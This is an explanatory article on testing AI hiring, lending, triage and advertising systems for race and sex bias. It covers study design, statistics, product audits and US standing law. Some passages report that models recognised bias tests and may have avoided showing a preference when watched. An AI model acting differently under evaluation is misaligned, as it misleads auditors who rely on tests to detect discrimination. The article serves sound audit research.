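Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether language models favour or penalise minority applicants, possibly because researchers tested the models in different ways. Some have a model rate one application at a time, some ask for a yes or a no, and others have it choose between candidates. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, used all three forms with the same applications. They found no gap by race or sex that remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. But being listed first helped a candidate about as much as belonging to any racial group or sex did.

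### A reversal in charity appeals

The experiment was a check on *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026), which gave 14 models 600 invented requests for help with rent, medical bills or education. Names signalled each claimant's race and sex. When the models rated requests one at a time from 1 to 5, those with Black names scored 0.09 points higher than those with White names. When the models ranked several requests side by side, Asian claimants came 0.067 positions behind White ones, and Black claimants ranked no higher or lower than White ones. The same models could therefore appear to favour minorities or to penalise them, depending on the form of the test.

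Lukk also had the models divide $10,000 among the requests in a group. When the requests differed only in the name, the typical model gave everyone the same amount, and the racial gap averaged $36. When the requests also described different problems, the gap rose to $121. Lukk suggests that the models may have recognised the first kind as a bias test. Part of the increase could be chance, though. The figures average the size of each model's gap and ignore its direction, so anything that makes the amounts vary more will raise the average.

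### Three kinds of question about the same applications

Vohra and Ravikiran took 12 profiles each for hiring, lending and emergency triage from *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026). They created applications by pairing every profile with 40 names, five for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes. Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3 each rated every application from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected it, and ranked applications in sets of four, with ties allowed. The researchers sent 40,726 requests, including those for follow-up tests.

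The audit separately compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with White ones, and women with men, in each of the three fields and for each of the three kinds of question. This made 36 planned comparisons. If names had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be an 84% chance that at least one reached the usual 5% level of significance.

The researchers therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which orders the p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the first with 0.05/36, or about 0.0014, the second with twice that, the third with three times that, and so on. Every result up to the last one that meets its threshold counts as significant. No result met its threshold.

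The result of a correction for multiple comparisons depends on which comparisons the researcher groups together. Morla and colleagues tested four models on the same kind of profile and found four significant results under the rule they settled on. All four were in hiring, and White men's names scored lowest in each. Their original rule would have given six significant results, and a stricter correction would have given three. Researchers should choose the rule before they see the results.

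### What the null result rules out

A test may find no gap because none exists or because the test is too weak to detect it, so Vohra and Ravikiran first checked their method by adding artificial gaps of known size to the triage rankings. The analysis estimated a gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It estimated gaps of 0.10 and 0.05 as 0.08 and 0.03, but these estimates were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The gap Lukk reported for rankings lies between the two smallest added gaps, so this check does not settle whether the experiment could have detected it.

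Equivalence tests provide better evidence. The researchers choose a margin in advance, here the size of the gaps Lukk had published, and check whether the data rule out anything larger. In hiring, the first 150 ranking sets were too few, so the researchers added 600 more. The estimated difference between Black and White applicants was then 0.008 positions, with a standard error of 0.027. The 90% interval, which is the one an equivalence test uses, is

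0.008 ± 1.645 × 0.027 = −0.036 to +0.052.

The whole interval lies within 0.067 of zero, so a gap as large as Lukk's is unlikely in either direction. The researchers disclose that they decided to add the extra sets only after seeing the first estimate. The margin also came from Asian claimants, but this calculation compares Black and White applicants, so the result doesn't directly rule out a similar penalty for Asian applicants in hiring.

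In all three fields, the ratings rule out an advantage for Black applicants as large as Lukk's 0.090 points. The rankings support a similar conclusion only in hiring, because the experiment could reliably detect only gaps of at least 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in triage. A penalty of 0.067 positions could therefore exist in either of those fields.

A smaller advantage for Black applicants in ratings may well be real. They scored 0.047 points higher than White applicants in hiring and 0.045 higher in lending. The lending result has a p-value of about 0.003, which would be convincing if it were the only test, but it is the strongest of 36 and is not significant after correcting for that number. When the researchers let two of the models reason before answering, the hiring advantage in their ratings fell from 0.075 points to 0.009.

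Vohra and Ravikiran also gave their five models Lukk's original charity appeals. Both gaps were in the direction Lukk had found, but neither was distinguishable from zero. The reversal may therefore depend on something in those appeals.

### The advantage of being listed first

Candidates listed first ranked 0.11 positions higher than they otherwise would have. This effect was 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest effect of race or sex on the same rankings. The difference between the two could be due to chance, so position mattered about as much as race or sex and perhaps more. If a researcher always listed the White candidate first, position alone would create a larger gap than the one Lukk reported.

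Forbidding ties in a paired test can create the appearance of discrimination. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) had nine models choose between pairs of résumés. When ties were forbidden, the models mostly chose whichever résumé came first, and one comparison with Anglo candidates produced an impact ratio of 0.39, which looks like severe discrimination. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models called at least 94% of the pairs equal, and the apparent discrimination disappeared.

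Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties, so their result does not show what the same models would do if they had to rank every candidate without ties. An employer with one vacancy has to choose, so a test should use the same kind of question as the employer's system. It should also show each pair in both orders.

The researchers nearly reported a false result because their schedule had assigned weaker applications to Black names. Under the original rating instructions, those applications averaged 2.96 points, compared with 3.39 for the ones assigned to White names. One rewording of the instructions seemed to lower Black applicants' scores by 0.32 points relative to White applicants' scores, but the effect shrank to 0.01 points when the researchers compared the groups on the same applications.

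### When a model recognises the test

In the most obvious ranking test, a model received four copies of the same application, one each under a White, Black, Hispanic and Asian name. The models ranked all four equally every time. This could mean that they were fair, or that they detected the test and avoided showing a preference.

Vohra and Ravikiran therefore built other sets in which all four names came from the same group and the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. The models ranked the applications equally in every one of these sets too, so the ties were not specific to race. Equal ranks are the natural answer when applications are otherwise the same, and such a set cannot reveal a preference.

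In a new session, the researchers showed each model a request it had answered earlier and asked what the request was for. Unprompted, the models described 89% of the obvious sets and 89% of the hobby sets as tests of fairness or bias. Since identical applications and a recognisable test always occurred together, the experiment can't show which of them led to the ties.

When the researchers offered a list of possible purposes instead, the models chose "fairness test" for 70% of the sets that disguised a racial comparison and 74% of similar sets with no racial difference. When asked an open question, they described only 2% and 5% of these sets, respectively, as fairness tests. Including the answer in the list evidently encouraged the models to choose it.

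Human employers can also notice a test. An employer who receives two nearly identical applications might discard both or take care to treat them alike, and either reaction would hide discrimination. Researchers therefore vary the layout and wording, and the 2004 names experiment sent most employers two stronger and two weaker résumés. A model that receives one application per request normally has nothing to compare it with. When asked the open question, the models described none of the single applications as fairness tests. A model that sees the candidates side by side, however, can also notice a test.

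The remedy is to make the candidates in a set differ in quality and to rotate the names among them. This example uses four sets, with quality running from 1 (strongest) to 4 (weakest):

| | Listed first | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Set A** | White, 1 | Black, 2 | Hispanic, 3 | Asian, 4 |
| **Set B** | Black, 3 | White, 4 | Asian, 1 | Hispanic, 2 |
| **Set C** | Hispanic, 4 | Asian, 3 | White, 2 | Black, 1 |
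| **Set D** | Asian, 2 | Hispanic, 1 | Black, 4 | White, 3 |

Each group appears once at every level of quality and once in every position, so neither quality nor position can favour a group overall. Vohra and Ravikiran used squares of this kind, and the models never declared a tie in these sets. The design is less precise, because no set contains two equally good candidates to compare directly. With 150 sets, the researchers could reliably detect only gaps of at least about a quarter of a position in hiring.

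Vohra and Ravikiran warn that names are a limited cue and their conclusions may not hold for photographs. They didn't check whether the models connected the names with a race, so the effects may have been small because the cue was weak. A good result in a test with names is therefore not evidence that a system judges photographs fairly.

Photographs may also make a test easier to recognise, because two edited versions of one picture, side by side, show the same clothes, pose and room, which few real applicants would share. Researchers could rotate the edited faces across different photographs and applications, as the square does with names.

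### How often a model disagrees with itself

The 16% flip rate in the invented example of 500 pairs means little without the noise floor, the rate at which a model changes its answer when given the same input again.

*Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI agents that make medical decisions change their answers when given the same case again. The researchers ran 16 invented cases ten times each. With their main model, 8.7% of the pairs of runs on the same case gave different decisions. The rate was lowest for sending a patient to intensive care (2.2%) and highest for advising caution with controlled drugs (17.9%). Across six models, the average rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Turning off random word selection removed the variation in three of the four models the researchers ran on their own computer, but a model accessed through a commercial service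 still changed some of its answers.

Bellibatlu and colleagues also worked out how much a real effect adds to the flip rate. If p₁ and p₂ are the chances that the system accepts each member of a pair, then

expected flip rate = average noise floor + (p₁ − p₂)².

Small effects barely change the flip rate because they are squared. If being White raises every applicant's chance of an invitation by four percentage points, the flip rate rises by only 0.04² = 0.0016, or 0.16 points, so a flip rate close to the noise floor is not evidence that a system is fair. A rate above the floor can also be hard to interpret. If the floor in the 500-pair example is 14%, the observed rate of 16% is two points higher, but its standard error is 1.6 points, so the excess could easily be due to chance.

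The net gap is more useful because random flips are equally likely to favour either applicant. At a noise floor of 14%, about 70 of the 500 pairs would flip at random, and on average 35 would favour each applicant and cancel out. Random flips still add about 1.7 points of uncertainty to the net gap in a typical test.

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, applied the same idea to pain treatment, where minority patients in the United States receive less care than White ones. They gave models descriptions of patients in pain and changed only the stated race and sex, or the name. One model, Ministral 3, changed its decision about strong opioids in 17.1% of repeated identical requests, and only slightly more often, in 18.8%, when the patient's stated identity changed.

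The noise floor has to be measured with the same seed setup as the comparison between patients. A seed is the number that controls a model's random choices. When Young and Matthews used the same seed for both patients, only 7.6% of Ministral's decisions changed. Comparing that figure with the 17.1% noise floor, which came from different seeds, would make the effect of identity look smaller than noise.

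In the larger part of their experiment, Young and Matthews tested 17 models in 24 combinations of model and settings. None of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole experiment. Six were significant after correction within a single model's results, and all six favoured Black patients. The average differences in pain ratings were all small, but in the first part of the experiment, which used six cases, the researchers couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often a model recommended strong opioids.

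Scoring the same CVs again can change who gets an interview. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) had models score the same 572 real CVs seven times, which they call a null counterfactual. In an average run, 18% of the candidates on GPT-6.1 Sol's usual five-person shortlists dropped out, as did 30% of those on GPT-6 Luna's. After the researchers added a name, sex, ethnicity or region of origin, between 4% and 15% of GPT-6.1 Sol's original top five dropped out, and between 24% and 50% of GPT-6 Luna's. Someone who ran each version once might have attributed all of those changes to the applicant's identity.

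As well as identical inputs, a researcher needs to test pairs with an irrelevant difference, such as two names from the same group or two slightly different crops of the same photograph. Laya, another model in that experiment, always gave the same score to the same CV. But after the researchers added a single line, between 12% and 24% of its shortlisted candidates fell off the shortlist, even when the line identified them as male, White or North American.

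When a test compares more than two groups, the noise check needs as many repeated runs as there are groups, because the gap between the highest and lowest scores grows with the number of scores. Morla and colleagues show that if the scores follow a bell curve, chance alone makes this gap 2.25 times as large for six scores as for two. In an early draft, they compared six groups with two repeated runs instead of six, found a ratio of about 2.4, and mistook it for a substantial disparity.

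### How many pairs a test needs

The flip rate helps a researcher decide how many pairs to send. Each pair scores +1 if only the first applicant succeeds, −1 if only the second does, and 0 otherwise. When the net gap is small, the variance of these scores is almost equal to the flip rate, so with n pairs the standard error of the net gap is about √(flip rate/n).

To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the 5% level, the gap must be about 2.80 standard errors, the multiplier that Young and Matthews use. Rearranging gives

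n ≈ 7.84 × flip rate ÷ (net gap)².

With a flip rate of 16%, detecting a gap of two percentage points takes 7.84 × 0.16 ÷ 0.02², or about 3,100 pairs. A four-point gap takes about 800, and a one-point gap about 12,500. The test with 500 pairs would have had only about a 60% chance of detecting a true gap of four points. Correcting for 36 comparisons roughly doubles the number of pairs needed for a result to meet the strictest threshold.

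This rule assumes that the pairs are independent, which pairs made from the same photograph are not, because they share any flaw in the edited face. With m pairs per photograph and a correlation of ρ between the results of pairs that share one, the usual correction is

effective number of pairs = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Suppose a researcher makes 3,136 pairs from eight photographs, 392 from each, and the correlation between pairs that share a photograph is only 0.05. The test then gives as much information as about 153 independent pairs, and the smallest gap it can reliably detect is nine points instead of two. Adding more biographies or repeated runs could never raise the total above the equivalent of 8/0.05 = 160 independent pairs. Using 784 photographs, with four pairs from each, would give the equivalent of about 2,700.

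Names cause the same problem. Young and Matthews found that one model, Gemma 3, rated minority patients' pain slightly higher than White men's. Most of the difference came from Greg Baker, one of the two names used for White men, which received lower ratings than any other name. If the researchers had used only that name for White men, they might have reported a racial difference.

Young and Matthews therefore average the results within each medical case before testing them, so that each case counts once. Their test compares the observed differences with those expected if the sign of each case's difference were random. Six cases allow 2⁶ = 64 patterns of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/64, or 0.031. No result from those cases could survive correction for the seven identities they compared with White men, however many times the models answered. With eight photographs,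 the smallest possible p-value is 2/256, or 0.008. To survive correction, a single strong result among 36 would need a p-value below 0.0014, which takes at least eleven photographs even if all of them point the same way.

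## Tests of products in use

A researcher who queries a model directly chooses the instruction, the pictures and the form of the answer, but in a product the vendor makes those choices and may change them without telling anyone. German journalists tested a tool that profiled job applicants by sending it videos. American researchers tested Facebook's advertising system by buying advertisements that differed only in the person pictured. New York City instead requires employers that use hiring software to publish figures every year.

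### Glasses, a headscarf and a bookshelf

The Munich company Retorio sold software that turned a short video of an applicant into a personality profile with five traits, including conscientiousness and neuroticism. Reporters at the public broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk tested it in 2021. According to the broadcaster's handbook for journalists, *Blackbox Reporting* (2023), they made several hundred clips in two ways, both meant to change one factor at a time. An actress answered interview questions in different outfits, always with the same words and in the same style. Video producers also edited recordings of a diverse group of people.

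The edited recordings are the better evidence because producers replace only the background and leave the performance unchanged. Even a good actress can't repeat a performance exactly, so a slightly different smile might explain part of the difference between two takes.

Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable* reported these changes:

| Change | Person in the video | Effect on the profile |
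|---|---|---|
| Glasses | White actress | Less conscientious |
| Headscarf | White actress | Much less neurotic |
| Darker picture | Black woman | Less agreeable, more neurotic |
| Bookshelf or art in the background | Asian man | Much more conscientious, much less neurotic |

Changing the sound had little effect, although Retorio said its software also analysed voices. The company replied, "Just like in a normal job interview, these factors are taken into account".

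That reply makes some sense given how the company trained its early software. According to the Technical University of Munich, Retorio collected 10,000 video clips and had people answer questions such as whether they would trust the person shown. A model trained on such answers predicts first impressions. If viewers think that people with bookshelves are more diligent, an accurate model will reproduce that opinion. A model that does this can't also correct the snap judgments of human interviewers, which vendors of these tools promise to do.

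In *Does AI Debias Recruitment?*, Drage and Mackereth (2022) examined how Retorio and two competitors advertised their products. They argue that a company cannot remove race and gender from such a product, because neither is a separate attribute that software could delete. Their evidence comes from marketing material, so it doesn't show how the software behaved. They also cite MIT Technology Review's test of another interview tool, myInterview, in which the tool's assessment of an applicant's personality changed with the language the applicant spoke.

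The Retorio test is weak evidence of discrimination. Each result in the table comes from one person, and only the headscarf signals a protected trait, religion. Employers would probably count lower neuroticism in an applicant's favour, so the headscarf may have helped. The darker picture showed the same Black woman as the original, so the comparison measures the effect of lighting, not race. To find a racial difference, the reporters would have had to darken a White person's video by the same amount and compare the two changes.

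The test is stronger evidence against the claim that the software measured personality. A bookshelf in the background doesn't make a person more conscientious, so even a few clear changes in score count against the tool, provided that they exceed its noise floor. The University of Cambridge's *Personality Machine*, built as a demonstration, lets visitors see their scores change when they put on glasses or alter the lighting.

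Retorio's *About us* now describes the company as an AI coaching platform. The 2021 results may not apply to its current software.

### Advertisements that differ only in the person pictured

Facebook's software selects which members of an advertiser's chosen audience see an advertisement. Whenever a user opens the site, advertisers compete in an automatic auction whose result depends on their bids and on the software's prediction of how likely the user is to respond. Two advertisements with the same budget and the same chosen audience can therefore reach different people.

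Facebook's ad-delivery software bases its predictions partly on the picture in an ad. In *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues ran ads with images so transparent that people saw only a blank space, while a computer could still read them. Facebook delivered these ads to almost the same mix of men and women as the visible versions. Users could not have been reacting to pictures they couldn't see, so the software must have been analysing the images itself.

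Kaplan, Gerzon and colleagues (2022), in *Measurement and Analysis of Implied Identity in Ad Delivery Optimization*, used this system for a paired test. They ran advertisements that differed only in the age, sex or race of the person pictured, and compared who saw them. The person who may lose out is the viewer, who might never see an advertisement for a job or an apartment because of who appears in it, whereas in a hiring test it is the applicant pictured. The researchers used both stock photographs, which look like real advertisements, and generated faces, which are easier to match.

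Facebook reports viewers' age, sex and location, but not their race. The researchers therefore used voter records from Florida and North Carolina, which list race, to build an audience of Black voters from one state and White voters from the other. They could then infer each viewer's race from the viewer's state. They ran the advertisement again with the states swapped.

Suppose that 64% of viewers are in Florida when the Black voters come from there, and that 58% are in North Carolina after the swap. The average, 61%, is the estimated Black share of the audience. If Florida voters are simply easier to reach, this raises the first figure and lowers the second, so the average largely cancels it out. If the same advertisement with a White person has an audience that is 52% Black, the picture has changed the Black share by nine percentage points. (These figures are invented.)

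In the real experiment, Facebook showed pictures of Black people disproportionately to Black users, and pictures of older people disproportionately to older users. An employer who pictures only White workers may therefore reach fewer Black jobseekers without choosing to exclude anyone. Not all the patterns matched users with pictures of people like themselves. Older women saw more pictures of children, and men aged 55 and over saw more pictures of young women.

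In June 2022, Facebook's owner, Meta, settled a housing discrimination case with the US Justice Department. It agreed to retire a tool that found users similar to an advertiser's existing customers, and to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System. The system compares the people who have seen an advertisement with everyone eligible to see it, and adjusts the bidding to make the two groups more alike. Meta introduced it for housing advertisements in the United States in January 2023 and later extended it to jobs and credit.

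The settlement set targets for the end of 2023. The difference in sex makeup between actual and eligible viewers had to be no more than 10% for 91.7% of the housing advertisements covered, and the difference in estimated racial makeup had to be no more than 10% for 81% of them. Court oversight was due to end in June 2026.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, found that the system reduced these differences but also raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people. The differences between groups can therefore shrink without anyone in the disadvantaged group seeing more advertisements. The system covers only advertisements for housing, jobs and credit, so the 2022 findings may still apply to other advertisements.

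### New York City's yearly audits

Under Local Law 144, which New York City began enforcing in July 2023, employers may use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent audit was done within the past year and a summary is public. They must also notify applicants. The audit consists mainly of impact ratios, which are each group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group.

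The law requires these ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. This invented example shows why the combinations matter:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 400 | 120 | 30.0% | 1.00 |
| White women | 300 | 84 | 28.0% | 0.93 |
| Black men | 120 | 27 | 22.5% | 0.75 |
| Black women | 100 | 26 | 26.0% | 0.87 |

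All women have an impact ratio of 0.97 compared with all men, and all Black applicants have a ratio of 0.83 compared with all White applicants. Both are above the 0.8 threshold in the federal four-fifths rule. The ratio of 0.75 for Black men appears only when sex and race are combined. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, and an employer may continue to use a tool with a low one.

If a tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants instead of the selection rate. This can miss a large disparity among the strongest candidates. Suppose two groups of equal size each have half their members above the median, but 15% of one group and 5% of the other are in the top tenth. The published ratio will be 1.00, but an employer who interviews only the top tenth will invite three times as many people from the first group.

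An impact ratio, unlike a paired test, can reveal a uniform rule that excludes one group more often, but it can also miss unequal treatment. Suppose the women in an applicant pool are better qualified, so that on merit 36% of them would be selected, compared with 30% of the men. If the software lowers the women's rate by six percentage points, the impact ratio will be 1.00, but a paired test would detect the unequal treatment. Impact ratios are also imprecise for small groups, as they were for the Texas teachers.

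The ratios do not show whether a tool judges applicants' faces, because a system that scores video produces the same kind of table as one that reads résumés. Auditors also depend on applicants to state their race and sex, because the city doesn't allow them to infer missing answers.

*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) recommends calculating both kinds of measure. In its example, a language model wrote résumés for 100 invented candidates and then added cues such as age or disability. The number of candidates who stayed on the shortlist was within acceptable limits for every cue. Measures of how far candidates moved in the ranking, and of how well the ranking put qualified candidates first, produced borderline warnings. One warning was for the neutral résumés, which had no added cue, so a warning alone is not evidence of bias.

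Few employers have published audits. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had student investigators check 391 employers, and they found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The rest did not necessarily break the law, which covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment. An employer can decide that its software doesn't do this, and outsiders can't easily check.

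Enforcement depends largely on complaints, but an applicant who doesn't know that software was involved has no reason to complain. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that New York City's enforcement agency had received only two complaints in about two years. The agency reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, though each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

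Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work from their faces, voices or other biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban also covers job applicants. It might not cover software like Retorio's, because a lasting trait such as conscientiousness is not obviously an emotion.

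Such software would still count as high-risk under the Act because it evaluates job applicants. The duties for high-risk systems, which include documentation and human oversight, were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

### When the model changes but its name does not

A yearly audit is useful only if the software stays roughly the same for a year. An employer that builds its own model can keep it stable, but one that rents a model from OpenAI or Google cannot ensure this, because the provider can alter or withdraw it.

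Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested how long an audit's result lasts. Models from five providers read a pitch for a start-up company and decided whether to invest and how much. The founders differed only in university and in name, which signalled sex and origin. The experiment ran in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, and none of its 248,400 requests included pictures.

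Only one of the four models from 2025 was still available under the same name a year later, a version of GPT-4.1. Its name includes a release date, which normally means that the model will stay fixed. Given identical instructions in both years, the model gave founders from elite universities an average of €16,950 more than other founders in 2025 and €12,966 more in 2026. French names had an advantage of 0.30 standard deviations over White American names in 2025, but this had disappeared by 2026.

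Taken together, the nine effects that Facchini measured changed more than chance would readily explain (p = 0.005). But no individual change was significant after the analysis accounted for multiple comparisons and the small number of founder names (36), so the smaller advantage for elite universities could be due to chance. Facchini's 2025 records also don't include the provider's statement of which model answered, so the attribution to GPT-4.1 relies on the code that sent the requests.

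In a repeat five weeks after the second round, GPT-4.1 gave elite universities almost the same advantage, which suggests that its results don't vary much from one run to the next. Claude Fable 5.1's advantage for elite universities grew from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in those five weeks, although the model name returned with each answer stayed the same. With only one repeat, Facchini can't tell whether the model had changed or normally varies that much.

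Replacing a model can move a bias from one decision to another. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and its 2026 successor did so 33 points more often. But among founders who received money, the elite founders' advantage in the amount invested fell from €30,435 to €9,403, so an auditor who looked only at the size of investments would have reported an improvement.

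Providers give too little notice for a yearly audit to be reliable. In the documents Facchini examined, providers promised from zero to six months' notice before withdrawing a generally available model. OpenAI and Mistral had both promised six months, but each gave only three for its model in the experiment. No contract guaranteed that a model would stay the same. In October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It announced the switch in its online list of changes, but not in the answers.

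Facchini proposes a new audit whenever the model changes, not just every year. Every answer should be labelled with the version that produced it, and contracts should require notice of changes. Employers should use fixed versions where they can, and keep the exact instructions and scoring rules so that they can repeat the test. These measures would be fairly cheap, but most of them depend on the providers' cooperation.

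Another proposal is to audit a whole class of models, on the theory that they share biases. Such an audit might identify some lasting biases, but it cannot replace a test of the model that an employer is using. Elite founders and women each had an advantage in all sixteen runs of the original pitch. The results for origin were less consistent, since the advantage for French names disappeared within a single model. Gao and colleagues also found that GPT-3.5's preference for White applicants and men did not persist in later models.

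### What outsiders can and cannot test

Outside testers can usually control a product's inputs and record its outputs, but they cannot see the code or the training data. Bayerischer Rundfunk notes that experiments are often the only way to study such a system. Software on a tester's own device is easier to examine, though some methods of reverse-engineering it may be illegal.

Testers' access to a product depends heavily on how the company sells it. Anyone can buy a Facebook advertisement, so Kaplan and colleagues could test the live system without Meta's help. They still relied on being able to upload a list of people to target and see viewers' locations, and Meta could remove both features. Interview software is harder to access because vendors sell it to employers. A tester who poses as an applicant normally learns only whether the employer sent an invitation, and can't tell whether the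 software or a recruiter made the decision.

Terms of service are another obstacle, since many forbid false identities or automated data collection, and a paired test may need both. In *Sandvig v. Barr*, researchers who wanted to test hiring websites for discrimination using fictitious profiles challenged the federal computer fraud law. A federal court in Washington concluded in 2020 that merely breaking a website's terms is not a crime under that law. But a company can still close a tester's account or sue for breach of contract. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with data from volunteers.

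EU data protection rules let applicants ask a company for the personal data it holds about them. Bayerischer Rundfunk used delivery riders' requests to find that their employer's app recorded 39 data points per delivery. An applicant might obtain their own personality profile this way, but not a matched applicant's profile to compare it with. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms such as Facebook, but it does not cover ordinary hiring software.

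Vendors and employers can test far more thoroughly than outsiders. Yashwant and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, designed a method that a company could repeat whenever it retrains its software. They demonstrated it on invented résumés and a ranking system that resembles commercial ones, so their results don't show how any product on the market treats applicants.

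## Who may sue over a failed test: from Havens Realty to the CoreLogic ruling

An outsider who finds that a system treats matched applicants differently can sue in US federal court to stop it only if they have standing, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court ruled that a tester could have standing even without wanting to rent an apartment. Later rulings have made standing harder to establish, especially for organisations, and most tests of AI systems that judge pictures cause no injury that a court would recognise.

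### A false answer for one tester and a true one for the other

Havens Realty owned two apartment complexes in a suburb of Richmond, Virginia, one with mostly White tenants and the other integrated. Housing Opportunities Made Equal (HOME), a local non-profit organisation, sent testers to find out whether the company steered Black renters away from the White complex. According to the complaint, Sylvia Coleman, who was Black, and Kent Willis, who was White, both asked about apartments on three days in March 1978. Each time, the company told Coleman that it had none and told Willis that it had vacancies. Coleman asked again in July and got the same answer, while another White tester was told on the same day that apartments were available.

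Coleman, Willis and HOME sued together with Paul Coles, a Black man who had actually been looking for an apartment. Coles won at trial. The trial court dismissed the other three plaintiffs' claims before hearing any evidence, so the Supreme Court had to decide whether their allegations, if true, described an injury.

Coleman could sue because of how Congress had worded the Fair Housing Act. Section 804(d) forbids telling "any person", because of race, that a home is unavailable when it is available. The Court read this as giving everyone a right to truthful information about housing. The company violated that right by giving Coleman false information, even if she expected the lie and never meant to move in. The result might have been different under section 804(a), which forbids refusing to rent to someone who has made a "bona fide offer", because a tester makes no such offer.

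The company had told Willis the truth every time, so it had not violated his right to accurate information and he could not sue as a tester. His visits were needed to show that Coleman's answers were false, but only the tester who received the worse treatment had a claim.

HOME could sue for a different reason. It alleged that the company's steering had interfered with its counselling and referral service for people looking for homes, and had drained its resources. The Court held that this would be a real injury to the organisation, but HOME would still have to prove it at trial.

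Despite her victory, Coleman's claim as a tester came too late. The Act then allowed 180 days to sue, and she sued slightly more than 180 days after her last visit. Congress has since extended the limit to two years for housing. A job applicant normally has to complain to the EEOC within 180 or 300 days, depending on the state, but many research teams take longer than that to publish.

### Is a violated right enough?

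In *Havens*, the Supreme Court treated the violation of a right created by Congress as an injury in itself. It took a stricter view in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit bureau, sold a product that compared people's first and last names with a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, and it wrongly marked thousands of files as possible matches. The lawsuit covered 8,185 people, and TransUnion had sent misleading reports about 1,853 of them to other businesses. The Court held 5–4 that only those 1,853 could sue over the errors in their files. The same law protected the other 6,332, but the Court found that the errors had not harmed them because TransUnion had not sent their reports to other businesses.

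Testers can therefore no longer sue just by pointing to a statute. Coleman would probably still meet the stricter standard, since the company treated her worse because of her race. In *Heckler v. Mathews* (1984), the Court had recognised that unequal treatment can seriously injure people even if they lose no money.

The Court had a chance to reconsider when testers may sue in *Acheson Hotels v. Laufer* (2023). Deborah Laufer, who uses a wheelchair, had sued hundreds of hotels because their websites did not describe their accessible rooms, as federal rules require. She did not plan to stay at them. Appeals courts disagreed about whether she had standing. After a court suspended one of her lawyers for misconduct, she dropped her remaining cases, and the Supreme Court dismissed this one as moot, meaning that nothing remained to decide.

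Justice Clarence Thomas wrote separately that Laufer had no standing. In his view, disability law did not give her the kind of right to information that the Fair Housing Act gave Coleman, so she was enforcing the law on behalf of the public. He thought that was a job for the government, whose officials answer to voters and can decide that a small violation is not worth a lawsuit.

This objection has some merit. One person with a web browser can find hundreds of violations in a week, and a small hotel may pay to settle a claim even if nobody was harmed. Sending thousands of automated applications to employers would be just as easy.

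One argument for letting testers sue is that a person whom a landlord falsely turns away usually cannot know it. Only someone who can compare two answers will discover the lie, and that person is normally a tester. The Supreme Court had also accepted deliberate challenges before *Havens*. In *Evers v. Dwyer* (1958), the Court let a Black man contest segregated seating on Memphis buses even though he might have boarded only to sue.

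Laufer's case lacked important evidence that a paired test is designed to provide. She could not show that a hotel had given her worse information than anyone else, because every visitor saw the same website.

### Money spent on testing is not an injury

HOME had complained that it spent resources identifying and counteracting the company's steering. For decades, many courts took this to mean that an organisation could sue whenever a defendant's conduct frustrated its mission and made it spend money in response.

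The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. was more cautious in *Fair Employment Council v. BMC Marketing* (1994). A civil rights group had sent Black and White testers to an employment agency. The court held that the group could sue if the agency's discrimination had harmed the group's other programmes, but that it could not count the cost of the tests as harm, because it had chosen to run them.

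The Supreme Court took a similar position in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024). Medical associations that opposed the government's rules on the abortion drug mifepristone had paid for studies, petitions and public education. The Court ruled that this spending did not give them standing, since otherwise any organisation could challenge almost any policy by spending a dollar against it. It did not overrule *Havens*, but called it "an unusual case". HOME ran a counselling service, and false information had damaged it much as defective goods damage a shop that sells them.

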